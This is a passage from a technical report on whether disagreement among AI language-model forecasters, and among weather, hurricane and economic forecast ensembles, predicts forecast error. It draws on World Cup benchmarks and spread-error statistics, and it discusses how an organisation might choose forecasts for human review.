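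Kohli makes a fairer comparison on the same sentence pairs. Ten human labels per pair were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset, while the nine models' labels were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison also favours people somewhat, because the most common human label was treated as the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could not be counted as a mistake. Human crowds are probably more diverse than panels of language models, but nobody has measured by how much on forecasting questions.

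### Three benchmarks from the 2026 World Cup

At least three groups have tested current models with web search on the men's football World Cup, whose 104 matches no model could have seen in training.

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a win, a draw or a loss in every match. The forecasts of any two models had an average correlation of 0.943. This is a correlation between forecasts, which should be high among good forecasters, since they would all give Spain a better chance of winning than a debutant. The gain from averaging is a better measure of diversity. The mean of the seven forecasts beat the typical model by only 0.0047 on the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes. That gain equals the variance among the forecasts, so the probabilities for a given outcome had a typical standard deviation of about 4 points.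 The forecasts of Spiro's older models, which did not have search, were four times as far apart. A disagreement threshold of 15 points would have flagged hardly any matches.

Little avoidable error seems to have gone unnoticed because the models agreed. With search, two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' consensus scored 0.498. If all the models are about as good as the market, an analyst has little to correct, and the trigger should not call for a review.

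*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with search, which had to name a single result for each match. They agreed in 76% of matches and were right in 64%, the same as always backing the bookmakers' favourite. A majority vote was right in 65%. The models predicted between 8 and 14 draws when 27 occurred, which Wang and colleagues treat as a shared failing. But a draw is rarely the most likely result of a match, even when draws are common overall, so a forecaster who must pick one result will seldom pick a draw.

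The third benchmark supports this reading. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked four models for probabilities, and each gave draws an average probability of 23% or 24%. Draws made up 26% of the results. The models' apparent shared blind spot may therefore come from how researchers posed the question.

Ding and colleagues' four models had the same favourite in 96 of the 104 matches. In the other eight, the betting odds were close to even, and three models agreed while one differed. A trigger based on disagreement between the models' picks would therefore have selected much the same matches as the simpler rule of reviewing the most uncertain forecasts.

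The models' accuracy figures imply that between 28 and 33 of the 96 unanimous picks were wrong. Gemini picked wrongly in 36 matches, at most eight of which were disputed, so at least 28 were unanimous. ChatGPT picked wrongly in 33 matches, so at most 33 unanimous picks were wrong. Most of these were presumably bad luck, since a favourite with a 65% chance fails to win about one time in three. For example, all four models backed Brazil against Norway, and Norway won. One of them had given Brazil a 55% chance, and a single defeat does not show that this estimate was wrong.

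### Where the agreement comes from

Language models learn from much of the same text, and that text contains human mistakes. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with the bias of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both the models and the people overestimated the chance of the event by 25 points. Five subject areas are too few to establish a pattern, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions, though there were only about 60 of them. If models and people do share biases, human review would be less effective, because an analyst might find the models' unanimous error convincing.

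Training after the initial stage also affects how correlated errors are. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, the error correlation between repeated runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. This shows that a model becomes more consistent with itself, but it is only indirect evidence that models from different companies grow more alike. Goel and colleagues' finding about instruction-trained models also suggests that they do. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, close to Kohli's 0.39.

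Search adds a third source of shared mistakes, since the forecasters may retrieve the same articles or the same existing forecast. In Schröder and colleagues' test, models mentioned betting odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often when they could search. Ding and colleagues found that each model's probabilities correlated with the market's at between 0.97 and 0.99. They conclude that models which read the same web share its errors. Five forecasters that have all read the same odds provide little more than one independent opinion. Reading the best available forecast is still sensible, and search improved the average Brier score by 0.023 in Schröder and colleagues' test, about five times the gain from averaging seven models.

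The forecasters' explanations also don't reliably show which sources they share. In the matches Ding and colleagues studied, Claude cited the market every time and Gemini cited it in 12% of matches, yet they usually chose the same favourite. An analyst who saw only Gemini's reasoning might think its forecast was independent.

### What creates useful diversity

Adding a model to a panel improves the panel's forecasts only if the model is reasonably accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. Aitchison and colleagues tested all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from five models with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model further trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the baseline score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the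 specialized model improved it by about 2.7. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, and dropping either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. All the models read the same documents, so the differences between their forecasts came from the models themselves. The test was small and had no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact gains.

Choosing the top model from each company may not provide this variety. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The three most correlated pairs each joined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

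Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to Kohli's panel, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. But when Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a specialist, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random reduced the correlation about as much, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

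Randomness is a particular problem for a disagreement trigger because it widens the spread on every question, including those the forecasters would otherwise get right, and so sends analysts more false alarms. *TimeSeek* (2026) shows that a model can make unusual errors without being useful. Of ten models, Intellect-3 had the errors least like those of prediction markets, but it did poorly on the questions that were hardest for the markets.

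Giving forecasters different evidence may work better than giving them different personalities, though in Li and colleagues' error model it helps less when all the forecasters run on the same language model. A ministry could have one forecaster search the local-language press, another start from past ceasefires, and a third work without betting odds or published forecasts. It should then check on resolved questions that each addition improves the aggregate, because an unusual source can also be a bad one.

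### Random checks of agreed forecasts

Using more diverse models reduces unanimous errors but won't eliminate them, and no disagreement threshold can detect those that remain. Lowering the threshold sends more disputed forecasts to analysts, but forecasts that all the models agree on stay at the bottom of the queue. If analysts only see disputed forecasts, the organisation will learn nothing about the rest until the events resolve, so it also has to send analysts a random sample of unanimous forecasts.

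Suppose 5% of agreed forecasts contain a mistake that an analyst would recognize. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% at 59 checks. The table gives the number for other error rates.

| Share of agreed forecasts with a mistake | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
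| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |

At the illustrative €150 per review, 59 checks cost €8,850. If the ministry finds no mistakes, it can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%. If the rate is 5%, it will find about three, which shows that there is a problem but gives only a rough idea of its size. Estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 460 checks. A small organisation needs slightly fewer checks to find a first mistake. If ten of its 200 agreed forecasts are faulty, 51 checks give it a 95% chance of finding at least one.

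All these numbers hold only if analysts recognize every mistake they see. If they recognize only half, they need 119 checks instead of 59. Analysts should therefore make their own forecast before they see the models' answer, because someone who first reads five confident explanations may well adopt the same error.

The outcome of one event rarely settles whether a forecast was a mistake, so the analyst should look for faults that are visible beforehand, such as reliance on an outdated report or a misreading of the question's terms. Outcomes are more informative across many forecasts. If the models agree on a 95% probability for each of 200 events, about 10 of those events should fail to happen, and 20 failures on unrelated questions would be strong evidence of overconfidence. This check takes little work, but the outcomes may take months to arrive.

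Another language model could check the forecasts more cheaply than a human reviewer, but it would do the job poorly. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A sixth AI forecaster acting as the checker would probably approve many of the errors the first five share.

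The checks should continue even if early results are reassuring, because a new model version can bring new shared errors. At five checks a week, the ministry would need twelve weeks to complete 59, and by then one of its suppliers may have replaced its model. The ministry could do more checks after each replacement and fewer in between. It could also add checks where a shared mistake seems more likely, such as when all the forecasters cite the same article or state low confidence. Low confidence was associated with worse forecasts in Schröder and colleagues' test. The ministry should leave these targeted checks out of its estimated error rate, which is valid only for forecasts chosen at random.

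## Ensemble spread and forecast error in weather and economics

For decades, weather services and economists have compared disagreement among forecasts with later errors. Weather is the better test because forecasts are numerous and most outcomes are known within days.

### How a weather ensemble works

A weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Nobody knows that state exactly, and small errors in estimating it grow, so weather services run the model many times from slightly different starting states. Many also add random variation to the model's treatment of processes too small for it to represent, such as cloud formation. The resulting forecasts are the members of an ensemble. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) tests both kinds of variation in a much simplified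 atmosphere. The variation determined how quickly the members drifted apart, but not how far apart they ended up. The paper also notes that the members of operational ensembles often stay too close together, so the spread is smaller than the forecast error. AI weather models can produce ensembles too. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model that gives a single forecast so that each new sample of random noise produces another member.

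An ensemble is reliable if the real weather behaves like one more member. For *M* members, it follows that

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = variance of the members × (1 + 1/M)

The 1 term accounts for the real weather's distance from the centre of the possible outcomes, and the 1/*M* term accounts for the chance error in averaging only *M* members. The spread-error relationship concerns whether spread and error match from case to case, so that forecasts with more spread also have larger errors.

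Weather spread differs from disagreement among AI forecasters because each ensemble member is one possible future, so the spread includes uncertainty that nobody could remove. If 30 of 100 members predict rain, the forecast is 30%, and the variance of the members' yes-or-no answers is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. This variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is 50%, so choosing the forecasts with the most spread is the same as the simple rule of reviewing those nearest 50%. Five AI forecasters that all answer 30%, however, have no spread. For yes-or-no events, evidence that weather spread predicts error therefore supports the simple rule at least as much as it supports a disagreement trigger.

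### Average spread and the bad days

An ensemble can have the right average spread and still be useless as a warning. Suppose half of all days are calm, with an expected squared error of 1, and half are stormy, with an expected squared error of 3. An ensemble with a variance of 2 every day matches the average error, but its variance is no guide to which days are stormy. An ensemble with a variance of 3 on calm days and 1 on stormy days also matches the average error, but a trigger based on high variance would flag the calm days for review.

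Whitaker and Loughe (1998) pointed out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that spread and error may not correlate strongly even when an ensemble gets the spread right every day. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation*, this is because spread estimates the expected error, and the error in a single case also depends on chance. Whitaker and Loughe added that the correlation should be higher where spread varies more from day to day, and they found this pattern in US operational forecasts.

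A standard calculation shows how low the limit is. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and the logarithm of the spread (here the standard deviation) is also normal, with standard deviation *β*. For a perfect ensemble, the correlation between spread and the size of the error is then the square root of

(2/π)(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²))

| β | Spread on a fairly uncertain day, relative to a fairly certain one | Correlation for a perfect ensemble |
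|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 0.13 |
| 0.28 | 1.75 times | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.53 |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.72 |

The two days in the middle column are one standard deviation above and below the average on the log scale. *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, maps *β* for simulated three-day forecasts over 21 winters. The map highlights values above 0.28, and spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic.

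Even a correlation as low as 0.34 can be enough for choosing what to review. At a *β* of 0.28, errors are 58% larger than average on the tenth of days with the widest spread and 41% smaller on the tenth with the narrowest. Whitaker and Loughe likewise expected spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. This suits a trigger that sends only the most disputed questions to an analyst.

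Spread is also more informative in some places than in others. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, studied winter forecasts for 14 to 46 days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They grouped forecasts of near-surface pressure patterns by spread and plotted each group's average squared error against its variance. The slope is 1 if differences in spread carry over fully into differences in error, and 0 if they don't carry over at all. At a point in northern Europe, the slope was 0.62 with 50 ensemble members. In parts of eastern Canada, it was indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed very low with 100 members. Slow changes elsewhere, such as El Niño, probably make some periods much more predictable than others in northern Europe but not in eastern Canada. Disagreement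 among AI forecasters could similarly predict error on questions about elections but not on questions about ceasefires, and a test that pooled the two would hide this.

### Predicting the error of a hurricane forecast

Hurricane forecasting is the closest working precedent for a panel of AI forecasters because it combines different models. *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Error* (Goerss, 2007) examined a consensus forecast that US forecasters routinely used, which averaged the storm positions predicted by up to five models. The US weather service, the US Navy and the British Met Office ran the models, two of which were versions of the same one. Goerss defined spread as the models' average distance from the consensus position and compared it with the consensus error in the 2001 to 2003 Atlantic seasons. The correlation between spread and error ranged from 0.28 for forecasts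 two days ahead to 0.63 for those four days ahead. Spread alone explained about 10–15% of the variance in error at the shorter ranges and 35–40% at four and five days.

Storm intensity was a simpler signal than spread. The consensus did worse on weak storms, and intensity alone explained about 10–15% of the variance in its error. Goerss combined the available signals in a regression that kept each one only if it explained at least 3% of the variance. Spread was the best predictor at four and five days and the second best, after intensity, at one to three days, so it added information beyond intensity. A disagreement trigger also has to add information beyond simpler signals, and the image-classification experiments did not establish that it does. The full regression explained just over 15% of the variance at 48 hours and nearly 50% at 120 hours. Equations fitted to the 2001 and 2002 seasons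 did about as well on 2003.

Goerss used the predicted errors to draw a circle around each consensus position, sized to contain the storm roughly 70% of the time. In September 2003, the models agreed closely on where Hurricane Isabel would be in five days. The circle had a radius of about 150 nautical miles, and the storm ended up just inside it. Later that month, the British model put Hurricane Kate more than 1,000 nautical miles from the consensus position. That forecast caused most of the spread and widened the circle to a radius of about 800 nautical miles. Kate ended up some 600 nautical miles from the consensus, so the large circle was justified. But Goerss tested only whether the error was predictable, not whether forecasters who saw a large circle could improve the forecast.

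Later results are weaker. In *Ensemble Tropical Cyclone Forecast Performance And Prediction of Ensemble Forecast Error*, Goerss and Sampson (2019) applied the method to a newer five-model consensus in the 2012 to 2017 seasons. Spread was the best predictor at every forecast length, but the regression explained only 11–22% of the variance in error. The models had improved considerably since 2003, which may have left fewer large errors to predict. The predictions still distinguished between storms. In 2017, the circles around five-day forecasts had radii from 124 to 365 nautical miles and contained the storm 71% of the time.

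The hurricane models also shared most of their errors. Goerss and Sampson estimated that the five-model consensus in 2017 was equivalent to only 1.4 to 1.6 independent forecasts, depending on the forecast range. ECMWF's 50 runs of a single model were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.6. Using models from different institutions thus did not guarantee independence, and varying one model's starting conditions produced more of it. The comparison probably overstates the single model's advantage somewhat, because disturbing the starting conditions makes each run less accurate and leaves more error for averaging to remove.

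### What a panel of three to ten can measure

The spread of a few forecasts is a noisy estimate of the spread that many would have, and this noise weakens the relationship with error. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, explain why. Some of the cases with the widest measured spread are ordinary cases whose few members happened to land far apart, so their errors are smaller than the spread suggests. The opposite happens among the cases with the narrowest spread. For a perfectly reliable ensemble, the slope of squared error against variance is

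V / (V + N)

where *V* is how much the true variance differs from case to case and *N* is the sampling noise in the measured variance. The table applies this to two of their synthetic examples, in which the true variance typically differs from its average by 26% or 53%. The second column is a related calculation for a question on which an unlimited number of forecasters would have a standard deviation of 15 points, the ceasefire ministry's threshold.

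| Number of forecasts | Measured standard deviation, nine times in ten | Slope, true variance differs by 26% | Slope, true variance differs by 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 26 points | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 6 to 23 points | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 9 to 21 points | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 13 to 17 points | 0.76 | 0.92 |

If the ministry reviewed questions only when the standard deviation of five forecasts exceeded 15 points, it would miss about 31% of the questions on which the true standard deviation is 20. A weak relationship between disagreement and error in a test with five forecasters is therefore poor evidence that disagreement is uninformative. Spaeth and Roberts found slopes well below 1 between spread and error in ECMWF's temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead, but over about 85% of the area the slopes were statistically consistent with those of a perfect ensemble of the same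 size.

The correction only partly helps the ministry. It changes the standard for judging the ensemble but doesn't make the measured spread any less noisy. Spaeth and Roberts show the effect of this noise with forecasts of the probability that a week's temperature would fall in the middle third of its usual range. With ten members, most of the forecast probabilities were between 10% and 60%, but the corresponding observed frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. With 100 members, the probabilities covered a narrower range, 19% to 41%, and the observed frequencies a wider one, 23% to 36%.

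The ministry could shrink each measured variance toward the average, much as Rupp and colleagues do. At a slope of 0.11, a question with twice the average variance should have an expected squared error only 11% above average. Shrinking doesn't change the order of the review queue if every question has the same number of forecasts. It matters more if some questions have three forecasts and others have five, because a group of three more often shows an extreme spread by chance.

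More runs of each AI forecaster would also help by reducing the noise between runs, but they would not change any permanent differences between the models. The calculation treats forecasts as random draws from one large population, and a panel of five particular models isn't a random sample of any population.

Standard reliability checks can also mislead. One compares average spread with average squared error. Another, the rank histogram, counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ordered members. For a reliable ensemble, the counts should be about equal. In *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) constructed forecasts that pass both checks even though each member varies twice as widely as the real weather. The spread and the error match because two faults cancel out. But whenever the forecast was unusual, the outcome tended to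 lie among the members closest to normal. They found the same pattern in summer temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. Its average spread looked right, but it gave extreme heat too high a probability, even after they removed its average bias.

Trying to fix the spread can then make matters worse. In another of their examples, the members again depart from normal twice as far as the weather does, their variance is 0.4, and the squared error of their mean is about 1.0, so the spread looks too small. Adding noise until the variance reaches 1.0 satisfies both checks but makes the mean no more accurate. Halving every member's departure from normal reduces both the variance and the squared error to about 0.1. A ministry whose AI forecasters disagree less than their errors seem to warrant should likewise check whether their forecasts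 are too extreme before trying to make them disagree more.

### Disagreement among economic forecasters

Economists have mostly asked whether disagreement among forecasters can serve as a proxy for how uncertain they are before the outcome is known. Two forecasters may both predict inflation of 3% while each thinks anything from 1% to 5% is possible. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, could measure disagreement and uncertainty separately because a long-running US survey asked forecasters for both a single figure and the probabilities of a range of outcomes. The spread of the single figures tended to understate the uncertainty in the forecasters' probabilities.

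Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, explained the gap with a version of the shared-error model:

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future shocks common to all forecasters

Suppose growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and common shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4 points in a calm year. A typical forecaster's error then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and disagreement accounts for 36% of its variance. If the standard deviation of common shocks rises to 1.2 points in a turbulent year and disagreement stays the same, the typical error rises to about 1.2 points and disagreement accounts for only 6% of its variance. Disagreement is therefore a better guide to uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast horizon is short. In the extreme case of the pandemic, forecasters in late 2019 broadly agreed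 about growth in 2020, and their disagreement widened only after the shock arrived.

The horizon has the opposite effect in Goerss's hurricane data, where spread was more informative at four and five days than at one to three. This is probably because differences between the models' estimates of the current weather lead to increasingly different storm tracks over time, whereas an economic shock that nobody foresees is missing from every forecast.

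In a more recent study, *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2021) examined individual forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey. They found an economically insignificant relationship between disagreement and uncertainty, and changes in volatility made little difference.

These results are stronger evidence against using disagreement to measure total risk than against using it to trigger review. An analyst could not have foreseen most of the shocks that affect all forecasts either, so a trigger loses little by missing them. But the economists' comparisons don't separate these shocks from shared mistakes that an analyst could correct.

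### What repetition allows

Goerss and Sampson could check 341 one-day and 156 five-day consensus forecasts from the 2017 Atlantic season alone. All the forecasts concerned the same kind of event, every error was a distance, and the outcome was known within days. Their method uses equations fitted to earlier seasons, so each new season provides another test.

A ministry's questions are less alike, and yes-or-no outcomes contain less information than distances. If disputed forecasts have Brier scores averaging 0.05 worse than undisputed ones with similar aggregates, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ministry would need about 250 resolved questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could reach that number sooner by pooling elections, trade disputes and ceasefires, but it would have to assume that the same spread implies the same expected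 error in each, which was not true of northern Europe and eastern Canada.

Weather services can also build a track record for a new model by running it on old dates. Spaeth and Roberts, for example, used forecasts for 2005 to 2024 that ECMWF had produced with its 2025 system. A weather model that starts from the conditions of 1 January 2010 has no access to that February's weather, but a language model may have learned how a 2010 ceasefire negotiation ended, and its search tool may return articles written afterwards. If all five forecasters have access to the answer, they will be accurate and will agree, so the test will overstate how well disagreement indicates error in a negotiation still under way.

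## Tests of disagreement as an error flag for language models

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the ministry's trigger, which would collect forecasts of a few hundred world events from several developers' models and check whether the questions with the widest spread had the worst scores. The closest published tests on forecasting questions measure disagreement between runs or prompts of one model, and most of the others use tasks with an answer key. Several tests compare disagreement with the model's own confidence, which takes less compute to obtain, and disagreement does not reliably flag errors better.

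### Forecasting questions

The best evidence for a disagreement trigger in forecasting is still a test by Dai and colleagues, in which the spread between runs of the same model predicted error better than stated confidence did. The test covered 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, with three runs per question for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for open models such as Qwen3-32B. It did not compare the spread with a simpler signal, how close the forecast was to 50%, so it is unclear whether the spread added anything to that signal.

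A signal learned partly from human forecasts did even better. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model on outcomes and the distribution of human forecasts to estimate, from a question and one AI forecast, how uncertain the forecast probability was. The model's estimate consistently tracked the Brier score, much as the spread of the human forecasts did. For Polymarket questions, the researchers used the movement of the market price over time instead of the spread of human forecasts.

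Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested disagreement between prompts. Gemini models forecast the quarterly returns of 232 assets, mostly company shares, under seven sets of instructions, each with its own approach to investing. Across 928 forecasts, the average error of the mean forecast rose from 10.3 percentage points in the 25% with the least disagreement to 21.1 in the 25% with the most. Forecasting no change for every asset produced a similar pattern, with errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points. The prompts disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast, so a disagreement trigger would have sent reviewers the forecasts with the largest errors, but the reviewers might not have been able to reduce those errors.

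Past volatility was also a better flag than disagreement. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest past volatility had an average error of 8.0 points, against 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement, but this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out the earliest of the four batches. The test provides little evidence about good forecasters, because the forecasts had almost no correlation with the returns. Half of the forecasts were also within about 3 points of zero, so their errors were within about 3 points of those of a no-change forecast. Ramdowar founded the company whose platform made the forecasts.

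Agreement on the direction of a price looked useful only when the forecasts were averaged. When at least six of the seven prompts agreed, the mean forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% otherwise. Using the majority's direction instead raised the 44% to 54%, which removed the difference. A ministry should therefore test its trigger on the aggregate it intends to publish.

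*ForecastGym* (2026) measures disagreement between different models, but plots it only as an average against the number of days until the event. News that arrives as the event approaches could change both disagreement and error, so the plot cannot show whether questions with more disagreement on a given day have worse forecasts.

Another of its results suggests that a disagreement trigger might miss many errors. An AI judge sorted 574 forecasting situations by whether the available evidence pointed toward the eventual outcome, against it, or both ways. For each of three models, about half of the forecasts on the wrong side of 50% came from situations where the evidence pointed against the outcome, and about a third came from situations where it was mixed. If models disagree mainly when the evidence is mixed, which seems likely, the trigger would miss the larger group. An analyst who read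 the same evidence would probably be misled too.

Disagreement with a market can be informative, but what it indicates depends on how confident the market is. In *TimeSeek*, Claude differed from the market price by more than 20 points on 68 questions where the market was close to 50%, and it beat the market on 81% of them. On 81 questions where the gap was also that large but the market was confident, Claude beat the market only 20% of the time, and its forecasts were much worse on average. A trigger based on the gap alone would flag both groups without indicating whether the market price or Claude's forecast was more likely to need correcting.

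In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored companies' calls with investors on thirteen measures. The spread of their scores had no significant relationship with the error of analysts' later forecasts or with how much the analysts disagreed. The models measured features of a text and made no forecasts, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement among AI forecasters.

### Runs and question formats

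Tests with an answer key are easier to interpret because luck plays no part in the answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 runs per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Agreement between runs always correlated positively with correctness, but fairly weakly, between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the middle one. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Models from 2026 would get many more of these questions right, but they could still give the same wrong answer consistently.

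Ding also tested whether agreement or stated confidence correlated better with correctness on 50 of the science questions. The correlation was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was better.

A single model can also give different answers when asked for the same probability in two formats. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, constructed 1,000 small artificial populations in which they could calculate the true probability of an event exactly. They asked four systems for that probability, once as a yes-or-no question and once as a choice between two options. In one case the true probability was 69%. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for decisions, gave 84% in one format and 97% in the other.

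Like the spread in the ambiguity decomposition, the gap between two answers sets a minimum for their average error:

average error = half the gap + distance from the truth to the nearer answer

The last term is zero if the truth lies between the two answers. In Jev's case, the average error was about 21 points. Half the gap accounts for 6.5 points, and the other 14.6 are error that both answers share and that cannot be detected from the gap.

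Across all the populations, half the gap between the two answers made up 52% of Jev's average error but only 11% of the error of Kev, an open model built for similar decisions. Kev's two answers were typically 6 points apart, and Jev's were 19 points apart. But Kev's average error was 29 points, compared with 19 for Jev, so choosing the more consistent system would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

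Chen and Li then kept only the half of the questions with the smallest gaps, as a disagreement trigger would. This did better than keeping a random half for two of the four systems, and better than keeping the most confident half for only one, Jev. Jev's gap also revealed the largest share of its error, which may be why disagreement worked there. Chen and Li chose this analysis after seeing their main results. The size of the improvement also matters less because, with a wrong answer penalized ten times as heavily as a referral, referring every question would have led to a smaller total penalty than any of these rules.

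### Texts that divide models also divide people

Disagreement between models may flag cases that people also find hard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled each text for whether it contained a feature such as negative campaigning. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more reliably, two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8% of the time for texts on which all three researchers agreed and 25% of the time for texts on which they split.

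The researchers also held out one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. On average, a model agreed with the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. There were only two possible labels, so when two people disagreed, the held-out person always matched one of them. The 66% is therefore how often a model agreed with the majority when the three people split two to one. The main analysis does not include a comparison with the models' confidence.

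If forecasting questions behave in the same way, flagged cases will be harder to review than ordinary ones. When three people split two to one, two of them picked at random agree only a third of the time, so the answer depends heavily on which analyst is on duty. Unlike many of these labels, a forecast can eventually be judged against an outcome. But analysts are likely to be less accurate than usual on questions whose evidence divides people, so their record on ordinary questions would overstate the value of review.

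A small drop in accuracy can be enough to make review harmful. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule under which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They tested it on six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It did not always beat the AI alone, but their analysis indicates that it does when people and the AI are similarly accurate and don't make too many of the same mistakes.

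Suppose the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and each person on 70%, with independent errors. The AI and the first person disagree on 38% of questions, and the AI is right on 63% of those. A tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time raises overall accuracy to 82.6%. If the tie-breaker is right on only 60% of the disputed questions, overall accuracy is 78.8%, below the 80% from always accepting the AI's answer.

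Clearer instructions can remove some disagreement before anyone reviews a case. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the definitions for one study of references to an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, although two small older ones did worse. This suggests that a ministry should first check whether its forecasters disagree about what would count as a ceasefire and, if so, clarify the question and run the forecasters again.

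### Which disagreements an expert can settle

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree, because those texts show where the instructions are unclear. If the aim is instead to learn as much as possible from each expert answer, a different choice makes sense. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) considers a language model that predicts how a group of experts would label an item. Its prediction may be uncertain because the experts disagree or because the model lacks information about their views. More labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

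Lail separates the two by counting the model's prediction as a number of expert labels, estimated from the model's past record. Suppose the model predicts that half of the experts would approve an item, and this prediction counts as five labels. If no expert has labelled the item, the estimated share who would approve has a standard deviation of about 20 points. If ten experts have labelled it and split evenly, the standard deviation is 12.5 points. Total uncertainty about the next label is the same in both cases, because the best guess is still 50%, but another label is more useful in the first case.

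Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could be sent for another expert label, ranking them by the model's ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The model's ignorance was about the same for every pair, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the existing labels. The method has so far detected where a model is ignorant only in an artificial test with dice, where its estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's true error and 0.08 with the experts' disagreement.

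This study measures disagreement among human experts, so it doesn't directly test a panel of models. But it shows the risk that a disagreement trigger will pick out questions on which informed people also disagree. If a ceasefire depends on a leader who has not yet decided, a fourth analyst's opinion may add as little as one more label on a contested sentence that already has a hundred.

Some disagreements also have little bearing on the forecast. For example, two AI forecasters may give conflicting accounts of a prisoner exchange that makes no difference to whether the governments will sign, so an analyst could settle the conflict without changing the forecast. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) examines which aspects of a case a person should assess when an AI has already scored all of them. One rule chose the aspects on which the AI and the person would probably disagree most. It did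 worse than rules that also considered how much each aspect helped to predict the outcome.

### Choosing a second model

In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (Kotte, 2026), neither the most accurate model nor the one that disagreed most with the first model was a good choice when only one extra model could be added. The models tagged words in a sentence, such as names or the details of a spoken command. The first model's tags were always kept, and the second model's probabilities were used only to improve the ranking of answers for a person to check.

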